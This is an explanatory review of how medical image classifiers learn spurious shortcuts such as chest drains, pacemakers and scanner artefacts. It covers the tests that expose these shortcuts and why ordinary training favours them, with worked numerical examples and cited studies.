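# Spurious confounders in medical image classifiers: empirical risk minimisation, group DRO and counterfactual augmentation on underrepresented groups

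## Diagnosis, artefact and the four groups they form

A medical image classifier is a program, usually a deep neural network, that takes a scan or photograph of a patient and returns a probability that the patient has a certain disease. Developers train it on images with known diagnoses, adjusting the network until its answers match. The procedure does not specify which part of the image should decide the answer. If a chest drain, a pen mark or the look of a particular scanner appears mostly in images of sick patients, the network can score well by detecting that feature instead of the disease. It will then misjudge patients who have the disease or the feature but not both.

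Pleural effusion is a build-up of fluid around the lung. On a chest X-ray, the fluid rounds off the sharp angle between the ribs and diaphragm, clouds the lung and blurs the diaphragm's outline. Many patients with effusion also have a medical device, such as a pacemaker, visible in the image. *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Kumar, Fathi and colleagues, 2023) describes a data set, built from the large public chest X-ray collection CheXpert, in which most sick patients had a device and most healthy patients did not. It contained 2,600 images of sick patients with a device, 260 of sick patients without one, 350 of healthy patients with one and 3,456 of healthy patients without one. A classifier that used only the presence of a device to predict effusion would be right on 6,056 of the 6,666 images, or 91%.

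The arithmetic is easier to follow with an invented data set of 1,000 images, half from patients with an effusion ("sick") and half from patients without one ("healthy").

| Group | Images | Answer of the device rule | Images it gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, device | 450 | sick | 450 |
| Sick, no device | 50 | healthy | 0 |
| Healthy, device | 50 | sick | 0 |
| Healthy, no device | 450 | healthy | 450 |

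The device rule classifies 900 of the 1,000 images correctly. It misclassifies the other 100, which make up the two small groups. As a result, the 50 sick patients without a device receive a negative result.

A group is the set of images that share one combination of diagnosis and artefact. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, also form one group for each pair of label and attribute. Here, two diagnoses, each with or without the device, make four groups. The groups of 450 are the majority groups, in which device and diagnosis are paired as usual, and the groups of 50 are underrepresented. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in whichever group the classifier does worst, and for the device rule it is 0%. A classifier that used the fluid and was right on 85% of the images in every group would have lower average accuracy than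 the device rule (85% against 90%) but higher worst-group accuracy (85% against 0%).

Medical papers more often report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the classifier gives a random sick patient a higher score than a random healthy one, with ties counting half, so chance gives 0.5. The device rule also does well on this measure. In 81% of the possible pairs the sick patient has a device and the healthy one does not, and in another 18% the two tie, which gives an AUC of 0.90. On the two small groups alone, the AUC is 0, because every healthy patient there outranks every sick one. An AUC computed over all patients can therefore hide a total failure in a tenth of them. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) also cautioned that the AUC is not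 necessarily the best measure of clinical use.

The device rule's 90% accuracy depends on the group proportions. With 250 images in each group, the rule would be right half the time, and with the large and small groups swapped, it would be right on 10% of images. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, use such a swap to explain the problem, with a correlation that is positive in the training data and negative at test time.

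### Artefact, spurious correlation, shortcut, confounder

An artefact is a visible feature of an image that is not a sign of the disease, such as a tube, a ruler, a text marker or the grain of one scanner. It causes a problem only if there is a spurious correlation, an association between a feature and the diagnosis that holds in the training data but need not hold elsewhere.

Papers define "spurious" differently. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, calls a correlation spurious if the classifier is not meant to use that feature for the task, even if the correlation is perfect. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020), the test is whether the correlation holds across populations and institutions. Older adults have a higher risk of pneumonia in general, so a classifier that infers age from the image may be using real information.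 Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, leave the decision to the analyst, case by case. That seems right, and it means that no algorithm can determine from the images alone which correlations to remove.

A shortcut is a decision rule, learned by a model, that uses a spurious correlation in place of signs of the disease. This term is also used loosely, and *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) applies it to the correlation itself. Distinguishing the two is useful because the correlation is in the data, and a model can in principle learn from the 1,000 images without adopting the device rule.

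Veitch and colleagues define exactly what it means for a model to be free of the shortcut. Let X(z) be the image as it would look with the device present (z = 1) or absent (z = 0) and everything else about the patient unchanged. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to the device if f(X(1)) = f(X(0)), meaning that adding or removing the device never changes the prediction. Nobody can observe both versions of a real patient's image, so they also derive a weaker condition that can be tested on ordinary data. When the disease affects the image, as it does in an X-ray, an invariant classifier must give the same distribution of scores to sick patients with and without a device, and likewise for healthy patients. This test can rule out invariance but cannot prove it. The device rule fails the test because, among both sick and healthy patients, its scores with a device are completely different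 from its scores without one. The test also needs patients in all four groups.

"Confounder" causes the most confusion. In the statistical study of cause and effect, it usually means a common cause of two variables, which makes them move together even if neither affects the other, but the definition is not settled. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, compared six candidate definitions and showed that the traditional one, a variable associated with both the exposure and the outcome, includes variables that create bias when controlled for. They propose defining a confounder as a member of some minimal set of pre-exposure variables that removes the confounding when held fixed.

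The pacemaker in the example is not a confounder by the common-cause standard, because it does not cause effusions. Heart failure could be one, because it causes effusions and also leads doctors to implant pacemakers. Yet machine-learning papers routinely call the device a confounder. Kumar and colleagues equate confounders with spurious correlations in their opening lines. Müller and Berens use both senses in one paper. In their causal diagram, the confounder is a common cause of two variables, but in their experiments on effusion they call one of those two variables, the patient's sex, the confounder. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recommends reserving the word for common causes, a sensible rule that few papers follow. In the discussion of particular studies below, the word usually has the loose sense.

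### Three ways the correlation arises

Sometimes the artefact is a consequence of the disease. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, with a chest drain, which then shows on the next X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reports that most of the pneumothorax images in its data contained a drain. This correlation may well hold in every hospital, but it is useless for diagnosis, because a patient with a drain has already been diagnosed and treated. A classifier could help only patients without a drain. The "elsewhere" in the definition of a spurious correlation can therefore include the same hospital a few hours earlier, before the drain was inserted.

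A common cause can also produce the correlation, even when the disease does not cause the artefact. Suppose the sickest patients in a region go to one hospital, whose scanner gives its images a recognisable look. Sicker patients are then more likely both to have an effusion and to have images with that look. The correlation weakens or disappears where patients are distributed across hospitals differently.

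The people who assemble the data can also create the correlation. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 X-rays from intensive care and 1,000 from an outpatient clinic, and half the patients in each place have an effusion. Whether or not they have an effusion, 90% of patients in intensive care and 10% in the clinic have a device. Device and disease are therefore unrelated in each department and in the hospital as a whole. If a research team takes its sick images from intensive care and its healthy ones from the clinic, it ends up with 450 sick patients with a device, 50 sick without, 50 healthy with and 450 healthy without, the same counts as in the invented data set. Epidemiologists call this selection bias. *A counterfactual approach to bias and effect modification*, a methods paper from the field, describes the general mechanism: when inclusion in a sample depends on two things, they become associated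 within the sample. Such a correlation breaks down as soon as the classifier is used outside the data set, even in the hospital that supplied the images.

Veitch and colleagues list only common causes and selection because they consider only associations with no causal link between the two variables. The drain does not fit their list, but it is too important in chest X-rays to leave out.

The table of four groups looks the same in all three cases. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) argues that, in medical imaging bias generally, different causal structures can produce data that nobody can tell apart by inspection, yet call for different remedies. According to *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025), someone who knows the clinic has to decide which links between feature and diagnosis are legitimate, and then judge the classifier by how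 it would perform on data without the other links. For the device rule, that means data in which devices are equally common among sick and healthy patients.

### Rare, absent and external groups

"Underrepresented" covers situations of very different difficulty. In the running example, each small group makes up 5% of the images, but real data can be more lopsided. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained classifiers on a version of CheXpert whose smallest group had 506 of 167,093 training images, or 0.3%. In CXRMultisite, a chest X-ray set from several sites, the smallest group had 574 images and the largest 299,089. A classifier can still learn from 500 images, and each one that contradicts the artefact penalises reliance on the shortcut during training.

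A group can also be entirely absent from training. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) deliberately creates such a case from CheXpert, using only two groups: 576 X-rays with both a pneumothorax and a drain, and 576 with neither. Deleting the 100 images that break the device rule from the running example has the same effect. The device rule and a perfect detector of pleural fluid are both always right on the remaining 900, so the training labels give no reason to prefer either. Yang and colleagues describe a related gap, in which the attribute itself never occurs in training, as when a hospital adopts a type of implant that no earlier image shows.

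Images from another hospital may not match the training images, even if all four groups have many training examples. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) sorts these differences by cause. An acquisition shift comes from the scanner or imaging protocol, a population shift from patient characteristics such as age or ethnicity, and a prevalence shift from how common the disease is. A prevalence shift alone can make positive predictions less reliable. If devices are as common among sick and healthy patients as in the running example, but only 50 patients in 1,000 are sick, the device rule is still 90% accurate. However, it now flags 140 people, of whom 45 have an effusion, so a positive prediction is right about a third of the time instead of nine times in ten.

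For a long time, few developers tested their systems on outside data. Kelly and colleagues cited a review in which only 6% of 516 studies of medical-imaging AI had done so. They also cited a chest X-ray system whose specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly cleared, ranged from 0.566 to 1.000 across five data sets at one fixed threshold. Those figures describe the field in 2019, but Müller and Berens still open their 2026 benchmark with generalisation across institutions and devices as the main worry. Absent and external groups together make up the out-of-distribution groups, and a patient can belong to both kinds at once.

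Three training methods recur in this literature. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary method, minimises the average loss (a numerical penalty for wrong answers) over all training images, so the two small groups together carry a tenth of the weight. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the highest group loss, so a group of 50 matters as much as a group of 450 if the network does worst on it. Counterfactual augmentation leaves the objective unchanged and adds edited versions of real images to small or empty groups, such as a sick patient's X-ray with the pacemaker removed.

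## Artefacts that classifiers have used, and the tests that exposed them

Developers usually check a classifier by measuring its accuracy on a random part of the data that they set aside before training. This cannot reveal a shortcut, because artefact and diagnosis go together in the held-out images just as they do in the training images. The device rule from the running example would score 90% on both. Protserov, Repalo and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, a study of gallbladder surgery, argue that such a test set rewards the shortcut. To expose a shortcut, researchers have to change either the patients they test on or what the images show.

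### Splitting the test set by artefact

In stratified testing, the researcher divides the test patients by whether the artefact is present and scores the classifier on each group, without altering any images. A pneumothorax classifier that relies on chest drains will do well on patients with a drain and badly on those without one.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) made the chest drain the standard example of a shortcut in radiology. Pneumothorax classifiers with good overall results did worse on patients without a drain, who are still waiting for a diagnosis. Across the study's data sets, performance on clinically important subsets differed by up to 20%. Seah (2021) traces the drain problem to large public training sets such as the NIH's CXR14, in which pneumothorax and drains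 are strongly correlated and drains have no separate label.

The overall AUC can hide such a gap because it is an average over the sick patients. In the running example, the device rule has an AUC of 0.95 for the nine in ten sick patients who have a device and 0.45, slightly worse than chance, for the rest, when each group is compared with all the healthy patients. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues add that serious diseases tend to be rarer than mild ones, so the small hidden subset may well contain the patients whom a missed diagnosis would harm most.

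A performance gap between subgroups is not inevitable. Seah's study tested a comprehensively trained network that detected simple pneumothorax with an overall AUC of 0.981. Its performance in every subgroup examined was statistically non-inferior to the overall result.

A stratified test requires someone to have recorded the artefact, or to go back and record it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also looked for unlabelled subsets by inspecting a classifier's errors for common features and by clustering the images algorithmically. However, *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the failures that matter in the clinic do not always correspond to the information developers have. A performance gap between two subsets can also have causes other than the artefact. Patients without a drain may have smaller pneumothoraces, which would be harder to see even for a classifier that ignored drains.

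### Testing at another hospital

External testing means running the trained classifier on images from a hospital that supplied no training data. If the classifier relies on a feature specific to the training hospital, its score falls.

In the best-known case, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks to screen chest X-rays for pneumonia, but the networks failed to generalise to outside hospitals (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, 2018). According to Protserov and colleagues, the networks could also identify the hospital system that an image came from, and even the department. Maps of the networks' activity highlighted the image corners and the laterality tokens, which mark the patient's left or right side. Kelly and colleagues report that the algorithm had learned to associate portable X-ray machines with pneumonia.

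Recognising the hospital helps a classifier predict pneumonia when some hospitals have much more of it than others. Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 X-rays, and pneumonia appears in 300 of the first hospital's images and 10 of the second's. A rule that scores every image from the first hospital above every image from the second has an AUC of 0.78 on the pooled data, but is no better than chance within either hospital.

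COVID-19 classifiers had a similar but more extreme problem when positive and negative X-rays came from different sources. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, credit DeGrave and colleagues (2021) with showing that classifiers trained on such data learn to recognise the source. Those classifiers also used the lead markers that indicate the patient's orientation. Cropping the images to the lungs removed the markers but left other shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues suspected contrast and sharpness, which vary with the machine and its software.

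To check, they randomly split 46,894 X-rays with no abnormal findings into two halves and altered the contrast or sharpness of one half, so a network that learned to tell the halves apart could only be detecting the alteration. They then ran these networks on COVID-19 collections. In COVIDx, a public collection, the sharpness detector separated positive from negative patients with an AUC of 0.84 and the contrast detector with an AUC of 0.81, although neither had been trained on any COVID-19 images. In three collections curated by medical professionals, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56.

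Zhang and colleagues also trained two COVID-19 classifiers, one on COVIDx and one on images from Henry Ford Health, where the positive and negative patients came from the same hospitals in the same months. These are the AUCs:

| Test images | Trained on COVIDx | Trained on Henry Ford |
|---|---|---|
| Held out from the training collection | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| BIMCV (Spain) | 0.61 | 0.79 |
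| MIDRC (several US institutions) | 0.57 | 0.75 |

The classifier with the perfect internal score was nearly useless elsewhere, while the one with the unremarkable score kept it.

A fall in the score does not identify the cause, since patients and scanners differ between hospitals in many ways at once. A classifier may also still be using a shortcut when its score holds steady. Protserov and colleagues warn that a test set from another institution can share the shortcut, and chest drains are an obvious candidate because hospitals everywhere use them.

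### Adding or removing the artefact

Altering the image gives more direct evidence, because the patient stays the same. Researchers insert the artefact into images that lack it, or erase it from images that have it, and compare the predictions before and after. This comes close to testing the invariance condition of Veitch and colleagues, which requires that adding or removing a device never changes the prediction.

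Some of the early cases came from skin images. A 2019 review by Kelly and colleagues describes an algorithm that was more likely to classify a skin lesion as malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers had appeared more often with cancerous lesions. This is only an association, since the lesions beside rulers may also have looked worse. In the review's other example, the ink markings that doctors make on the skin around a lesion before surgery falsely raised a network's melanoma scores and so increased its false positives.

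Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, measured the effect of coloured calibration patches in skin images. In their data from the ISIC archive, a large public collection, the patches appeared in 46% of the 19,298 benign images and none of the 2,506 malignant ones. They trained a standard network on these data, then pasted patches into 361 malignant test images, leaving out cases in which the patch would have covered the lesion. Sensitivity, the share of malignant lesions the network caught, fell from 0.886 to 0.191. When they erased the patches from benign images and used a second network to fill the gaps with plausible skin, specificity fell from 0.999 to 0.788.

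Editing an image can disturb a classifier in ways unrelated to the artefact, so controls are important. Filling in random areas of images that had no patch lowered sensitivity only from 0.902 to 0.870. Filling in the exact area that a pasted patch would have covered did not produce the large drops either, so the patch itself caused them, not the skin underneath.

Nauta and colleagues also retrained the network on images from which they had erased every patch. This network could not have learned to associate patches with benign lesions, yet pasting patches into malignant images still cut its sensitivity from 0.839 to 0.512. They suggest that the patches were unlike anything in its training data. If so, unfamiliarity may also have caused part of the original network's collapse, and a drop in performance on an insertion test does not always indicate a learned shortcut.

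Nauta and colleagues' results also show how much a stratified test can overstate reliance on an artefact. The original network's specificity was 0.999 on benign images with a patch and 0.537 on test images without one, a gap of 46 percentage points, but erasing the patches lowered specificity by only 21 points. They think the patches may have occurred more often beside clearly benign lesions, which would explain much of the remaining gap.

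Surgical video allows a version of this test without any editing, because the instruments move while the patient stays almost still. Protserov and colleagues studied segmentation models, rather than classifiers, that label each pixel in video of keyhole gallbladder removal as safe to cut, dangerous or background. Surgeons normally keep the tips of their dissecting instruments in the safe zone and point the light there too, so a model can find the zone from the equipment instead of the anatomy.

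From 23 short video fragments, the team chose pairs of frames in which the instruments had moved but the background had barely changed. They measured how much the model's predictions for the two frames overlapped, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average was 0.87, with 0.67 in the worst video. In the examples shown, the predicted safe zone was larger when the instrument was present. Some of the disagreement may be legitimate, since a moving instrument hides different tissue in each frame. The lighting test avoids this problem. When the team simulated a brighter spot inside the predicted safe zone, an average of 5% of the pixels first labelled dangerous switched to safe, an error that could lead a surgeon to cut in the wrong place.

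The training data came from 136 institutions in 37 countries, but the model still learned the shortcut, presumably because surgeons everywhere hold their instruments where they intend to cut. Training with instruments pasted in at random positions raised the average overlap to 0.91, and training with random lighting reduced the 5% to 1.5%. A model trained with both changes scored about the same as the original on the ordinary test set, where equipment and anatomy were still correlated. Protserov and colleagues expect the shortcut to harm inexperienced surgeons most, because they may position instruments and lights differently, but have not yet tested this.

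Tests that insert or remove an artefact work only if someone has already thought of the artefact and can cut it out of the image. They work for a coloured patch but not for a scanner's contrast, because the contrast affects every pixel, including those that show the disease.

### Hiding the disease

Masking does not require a list of suspected artefacts. The researcher blacks out the part of the image where the disease should be visible, and if the classifier is still accurate, it must be using information from elsewhere.

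In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) used masking to study classifiers for five conditions on 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. They trained one set of classifiers on full images and four more sets on masked images, which showed only the lungs, only a rectangle around the lungs, everything outside the lungs' outline, or everything outside the rectangle. They then tested each set on all five kinds of image.

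Every set of classifiers did well on images masked in the same way as its training images. For effusion, the AUCs were between 0.85 and 0.93. For pneumonia, classifiers trained and tested on images with the whole rectangle missing still reached 0.74. A simple statistical model that used only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.60, so those three variables do not explain the 0.74.

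The classifiers trained on full images, which are the more realistic case, did better on images without lungs than on images with only lungs for all five conditions. For effusion, pneumonia and atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung), their AUC on the lungs alone was near or below chance.

Part of this has innocent explanations, since fluid around the lung can remain visible outside its outline, and the heart remains visible when only the lungs are removed. Sourget and colleagues therefore gave 75 images, masked and unmasked, to a radiology resident with five years of experience. The images without lungs contained 35 instances of the five conditions, and the resident found two, one of which was an enlarged heart. This suggests that a trained reader could hardly see what the classifiers were using. However, the comparison is small and relies on a single reader, who also found the full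 images difficult, partly because he wasn't told the direction of the beam. It also cannot exclude real signs of disease that are too faint for a person to notice.

Training classifiers on the lungs alone did not make them reliable elsewhere. On ChestX-ray14, an American collection, their AUCs were 0.53 to 0.60, against 0.56 to 0.72 for classifiers trained on full images. A classifier can therefore perform poorly at another hospital even if it never saw the borders and markers of the images.

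Sourget and colleagues repeated the experiment on 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye, with glaucoma as the diagnosis. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and particularly from how large the pale cup at its centre is relative to the whole disc. Classifiers trained and tested without the disc had an AUC of 0.58, or 0.44 with a whole rectangle missing, while those given only the disc reached 0.78. The AUCs alone therefore showed no sign of a shortcut.

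The team then varied the size of the mask in images of one diagnosis and left the others unchanged. The classifier trained on discs alone reached an AUC of 1.00 at the smallest enlargement because it was responding to the size of the visible disc, which alone does not indicate glaucoma. Masking cannot detect this kind of shortcut, since the misleading feature lies inside the region that doctors examine. Disc size also differs between populations, so the shortcut could cause more errors for patients from a population that is rare in the training data.

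### Changing the scanner, sex or age with generated images

Some attributes affect the whole image, so researchers can't paste them in or black them out. Two papers from 2026 instead use generative models to change one attribute of a patient's image while largely preserving the anatomy. Kumar and colleagues had already used generated images to measure a classifier's reliance on visible devices with the Spurious Correlation Latching Score.

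In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested whether generated images that change the scanner and the patient's recorded sex can predict how classifiers will perform on real images. They trained pneumonia classifiers on PadChest images from a single manufacturer, either Philips or IDC, and altered the test images to look as if they came from the other. They also tested the classifiers on real images from the other manufacturer, matched for age and frequency of pneumonia. They recorded each classifier's change in average precision, which measures how well it ranks sick patients above the rest. For comparison, they applied five simple perturbations to the test images: blurring and changes to gamma (the brightness of the mid-tones), contrast, brightness and sharpness.

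Score changes on generated images had a correlation of 0.93 with those on real images, compared with 0.30 for sharpening, the best of the simple perturbations. On Philips images, the real scores fell substantially, and the simple perturbations underestimated the fall. On IDC images, the real scores rose, and only the generated images showed this rise. For recorded sex, the correlation was 0.85, compared with about 0.47 for the best perturbation.

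The correlation of 0.93 pools 18 classifiers, nine moved from one scanner to the other and nine moved the opposite way, so a test can correlate strongly just by distinguishing the move that lowered performance from the one that raised it. Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two lists agree in order, was only 0.49 for the scanner experiment. A test that always distinguished the two moves, but ordered the nine classifiers within each at random, would average about 0.53. The scanner results are therefore good evidence that generated images can predict which change of scanner will do harm, but weak evidence that they can identify the most robust classifier. Tau was higher, at 0.70, in the experiment on recorded sex.

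Stammel and colleagues also tested classifiers of breast density on mammograms. Tests on the generated images gave the right direction of performance change in 96% of cases but underestimated some of the losses. For one of the three scanners, the average error was almost the same as with a gamma change (0.031 against 0.033), and for another it was larger than with any simple perturbation. The generative model also had to be trained on images from the target scanner, so the method can spare a hospital from labelling those images with diagnoses but cannot be used for a scanner from which no images are available.

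Counterfactual marginalisation, which Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, propose, changes sex and age. For each chest X-ray, a generative model produces 16 versions, covering two sexes and eight ages from 20 to 90. The classifier scores all of them, and the average is the marginalised prediction:

p̄ = (1/16) × [g(x₁) + g(x₂) + … + g(x₁₆)]

Here g(x) is the predicted probability of effusion for one version. Ibrahim and colleagues calculate the usual loss on p̄ instead of the original prediction, and check whether p̄ is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 30% of patients with a score of 0.3 have an effusion. They also compute a flip rate, the share of versions for which the yes-or-no decision differs from the decision on the original image. Calculating the flip rate doesn't require a diagnosis, so a hospital could do it on unlabelled X-rays.

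To test whether these measures detect bias, they built classifiers with known amounts of it. In one series, they added a fixed amount to the score of every female patient. In others, they removed training images so that effusion became correlated with sex or age. A good measure should worsen at each of the nine steps towards more bias. On CheXpert, averaged over three repetitions, the ordinary loss worsened at 6.3 steps and the marginalised loss at 8.3. In the series with the added score, the ordinary loss barely changed until the last step (0.444, 0.445, 0.443, 0.502), while the marginalised loss rose at every step (0.501, 0.612, 0.629, 0.677).

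Ibrahim and colleagues compared their measures with the ordinary loss but not with simple perturbations, so blurring or changing the contrast might have ranked the biased classifiers just as well. The absolute values are also hard to interpret. When they trained on CheXpert and tested on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from another hospital, the flip rate was 14.3% for the classifier with no added bias and 15.8% for the one with the strongest sex bias in its training data. The 14.3% could mean that the ordinary classifier already relies on age and sex, or that the generative model changes more than it should.

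That last possibility affects both methods. Zhang and colleagues ran their contrast detector on a mixture of real X-rays and synthetic ones that a generative model had produced from text prompts. The detector told the two apart almost perfectly, although the synthetic images looked convincing. A classifier sensitive to contrast might therefore respond to how the generator renders images rather than to the changed attribute. Passing each image through the generator with its attributes unchanged, and checking that the prediction stays the same, would help to distinguish these effects.

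### Why heat maps are weak evidence

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected the prediction. SHAP, the method used in *Mask of Truth*, divides the image into small regions, covers them in many combinations and assigns each region a share of the resulting change in the output. Such maps help identify artefacts that a classifier may be using. In the 2018 pneumonia study they highlighted the corners of the images, and Sourget and colleagues found classifiers using pacemakers, as well as the heart itself, to diagnose an enlarged heart.

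An attribution map shows which parts of an image influenced the classifier, but not which feature in those parts it used. In the glaucoma experiment, SHAP highlighted the optic disc, as a doctor would hope, and only changing the mask size revealed that the classifier might be measuring the disc instead of comparing it with the cup. A chest drain lying across the lung would create the same ambiguity. In contrast, on X-rays without lungs, SHAP marked places at the edge of the image where nobody could see any reason for it.

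Heat maps are also poorly suited to features spread across the whole image, such as the noise of a particular scanner, because there is no single region to highlight. Each map explains only one prediction, so a hospital cannot use a handful of them to work out how many of its patients would get a different result without the artefact. Zhang and colleagues cite research suggesting that such maps may not explain why a model generalises poorly.

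Other methods examine the network's internal representation, the list of numbers into which it converts an image before giving an answer. They check whether those numbers reveal an attribute such as the patient's sex, even among patients with the same diagnosis. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 such detectors on artificial data. Three gave a positive result every time, even when the data contained no shortcut. Requiring at least seven detectors to agree eliminated the false positives. Such agreement establishes that the information is available inside the network, but testing whether the classifier uses it for the diagnosis requires changing the attribute and observing the prediction.

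## Why ERM learns the artefact

Ordinary training, or ERM, looks for the network weights that minimise the average loss. For n images x₁ to xₙ with diagnoses y₁ to yₙ, and a network f with weights θ, that loss is

L(θ) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here ℓ is the loss on a single image. Most classifiers use the logarithmic loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct diagnosis. For the running example of 1,000 images, collecting the terms by group turns the same formula into

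L(θ) = 0.45 × L(sick, device) + 0.05 × L(sick, no device) + 0.05 × L(healthy, device) + 0.45 × L(healthy, no device)

where each L on the right is the average loss within one group. Every group therefore counts in proportion to its size. A change to the network that lowers the loss by 0.2 in the majority groups and raises it by 1.5 in the small ones still counts as progress, because 0.9 × 0.2 is more than 0.1 × 1.5. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, define average accuracy in the same way, as a sum of group accuracies weighted by each group's share of the training images.

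### When the artefact is the better cue

Suppose the images contain exactly two useful yes/no cues. One is the device, which matches the diagnosis in 90% of images, as before. The other is a visible sign of disease, such as a blunted angle between the ribs and diaphragm. The sign matches the diagnosis in 85% of images for every combination of diagnosis and device status, so the two cues are independent given the diagnosis.

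The best way to combine such cues is to add their log-odds, which measure how strongly each cue indicates the presence or absence of disease. The device contributes ln(0.90/0.10) = ln 9 = 2.20 and the sign contributes ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73. If both point to an effusion, the total is 3.93, a probability of 98%. If they conflict, the device outweighs the sign by 0.46. A patient with the sign but no device therefore gets a 39% probability of effusion and a negative result. Counting the images gives the same figure, since on average 42.5 sick and 67.5 healthy patients have the sign without a device.

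| Classifier | Accuracy, majority groups | Accuracy, small groups | Accuracy, all images | AUC, all images | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign only | 85% | 85% | 85% | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Device only | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Both, added as log-odds | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.96 | 0.22 |

The classifier in the bottom row has the lowest loss and the highest AUC that any classifier limited to these two cues can reach on data with this mix of groups. Yet it misclassifies every patient in both small groups, where its average loss is 1.40, compared with 0.09 in the majority groups. The classifier that ignores the device has a loss of 0.42 in every group, but ERM does not select it because using the device lowers the loss on 90% of the images.

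If the sign is right 95% of the time, its log-odds rise to ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. The classifier then follows the sign whenever the sign and the device disagree, so its accuracy is 95% in all four groups. The device still affects the classifier's confidence. A patient with the sign but no device gets a 68% probability of effusion, so a hospital that acts only on scores above 70% would still miss the effusion.

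ERM can therefore fail even when the optimisation works correctly, because it minimises average loss on data in which the device is informative. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off between a regression model's reliance on a spurious feature and its test loss, so using the feature can improve results as long as the test data resemble the training data.

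The calculation also suggests that a shortcut should take over at a weaker correlation when the disease is hard to see. Results from Müller and Berens, who varied the correlation in the training data and tested on data with it reversed, are consistent with this. For handwritten digits, with stroke thickness as the shortcut, methods designed to counter it barely improved on ERM until the correlation exceeded 85%. For effusion on chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the shortcut, several methods already helped between 70% and 85%. An effusion is presumably harder to recognise than a digit, but the two experiments also differ in other ways.

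### When the disease sign is the better cue

Real networks may rely on the device even when the sign is more reliable. Explanations differ mainly in their assumptions about the data.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, attribute ERM's reliance on the artefact to a preference for simple features. They measure a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. One piece is enough when a single threshold separates sick patients from healthy ones, but the boundary needs four when the two groups alternate in five bands.

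"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" used artificial data sets in which one simple feature and many complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. It also used images made by stacking a handwritten 0 or 1 on top of a photograph of a car or a truck. To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled one feature among the test examples so that it no longer predicted the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones made no difference, so networks trained on the stacked images were using the digit and ignoring the vehicle.

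In another artificial data set, a classifier could reach at most 95% accuracy using the simple feature and 100% using the complex features, but the networks still relied only on the simple one. The simple feature corresponds to a device in a medical image that is easier to learn than the sign of the disease but predicts the disease less well.

Shah and colleagues proved that the preference exists for networks with one hidden layer, on a stylised data set with one simple feature, one complex feature and noise. They conjecture that it extends to real data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the early demonstrations used partly synthetic data because the field had no general, rigorous definition of a feature. They supply a definition and a fuller analysis, again for one hidden layer. The straight pieces needed to recognise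 a chest drain or a faint pneumothorax are hard to count, so this work applies to X-rays only by analogy.

Another explanation is that once the network classifies an image confidently and correctly, that image has little further influence on training, even if the network has never used the disease sign in it. With the logarithmic loss, the size of each image's gradient at the network's output is 1 − p, where p is the probability the network already gives the correct diagnosis.

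In the running example, p starts at 0.5 for every image. The 850 images in which the sign is right pull the network towards using it and the other 150 pull it away, a net pull of 700 × 0.5 = 350. If the network learns the device first, so that p is 0.9 in the majority groups and 0.1 in the small ones, the net pull towards the sign falls to 126, half of it from the 100 images in the small groups. Without those images, the device would always be right, p would keep rising towards 1 and the pull would shrink towards zero.

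*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for this effect, in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) illustrates it with a small network with two inputs and 500 hidden units. When no straight line could separate the two classes, the network used both inputs. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could barely separate the classes, the network ignored the second input. Longer training, a different optimiser and common safeguards against overfitting did not change this.

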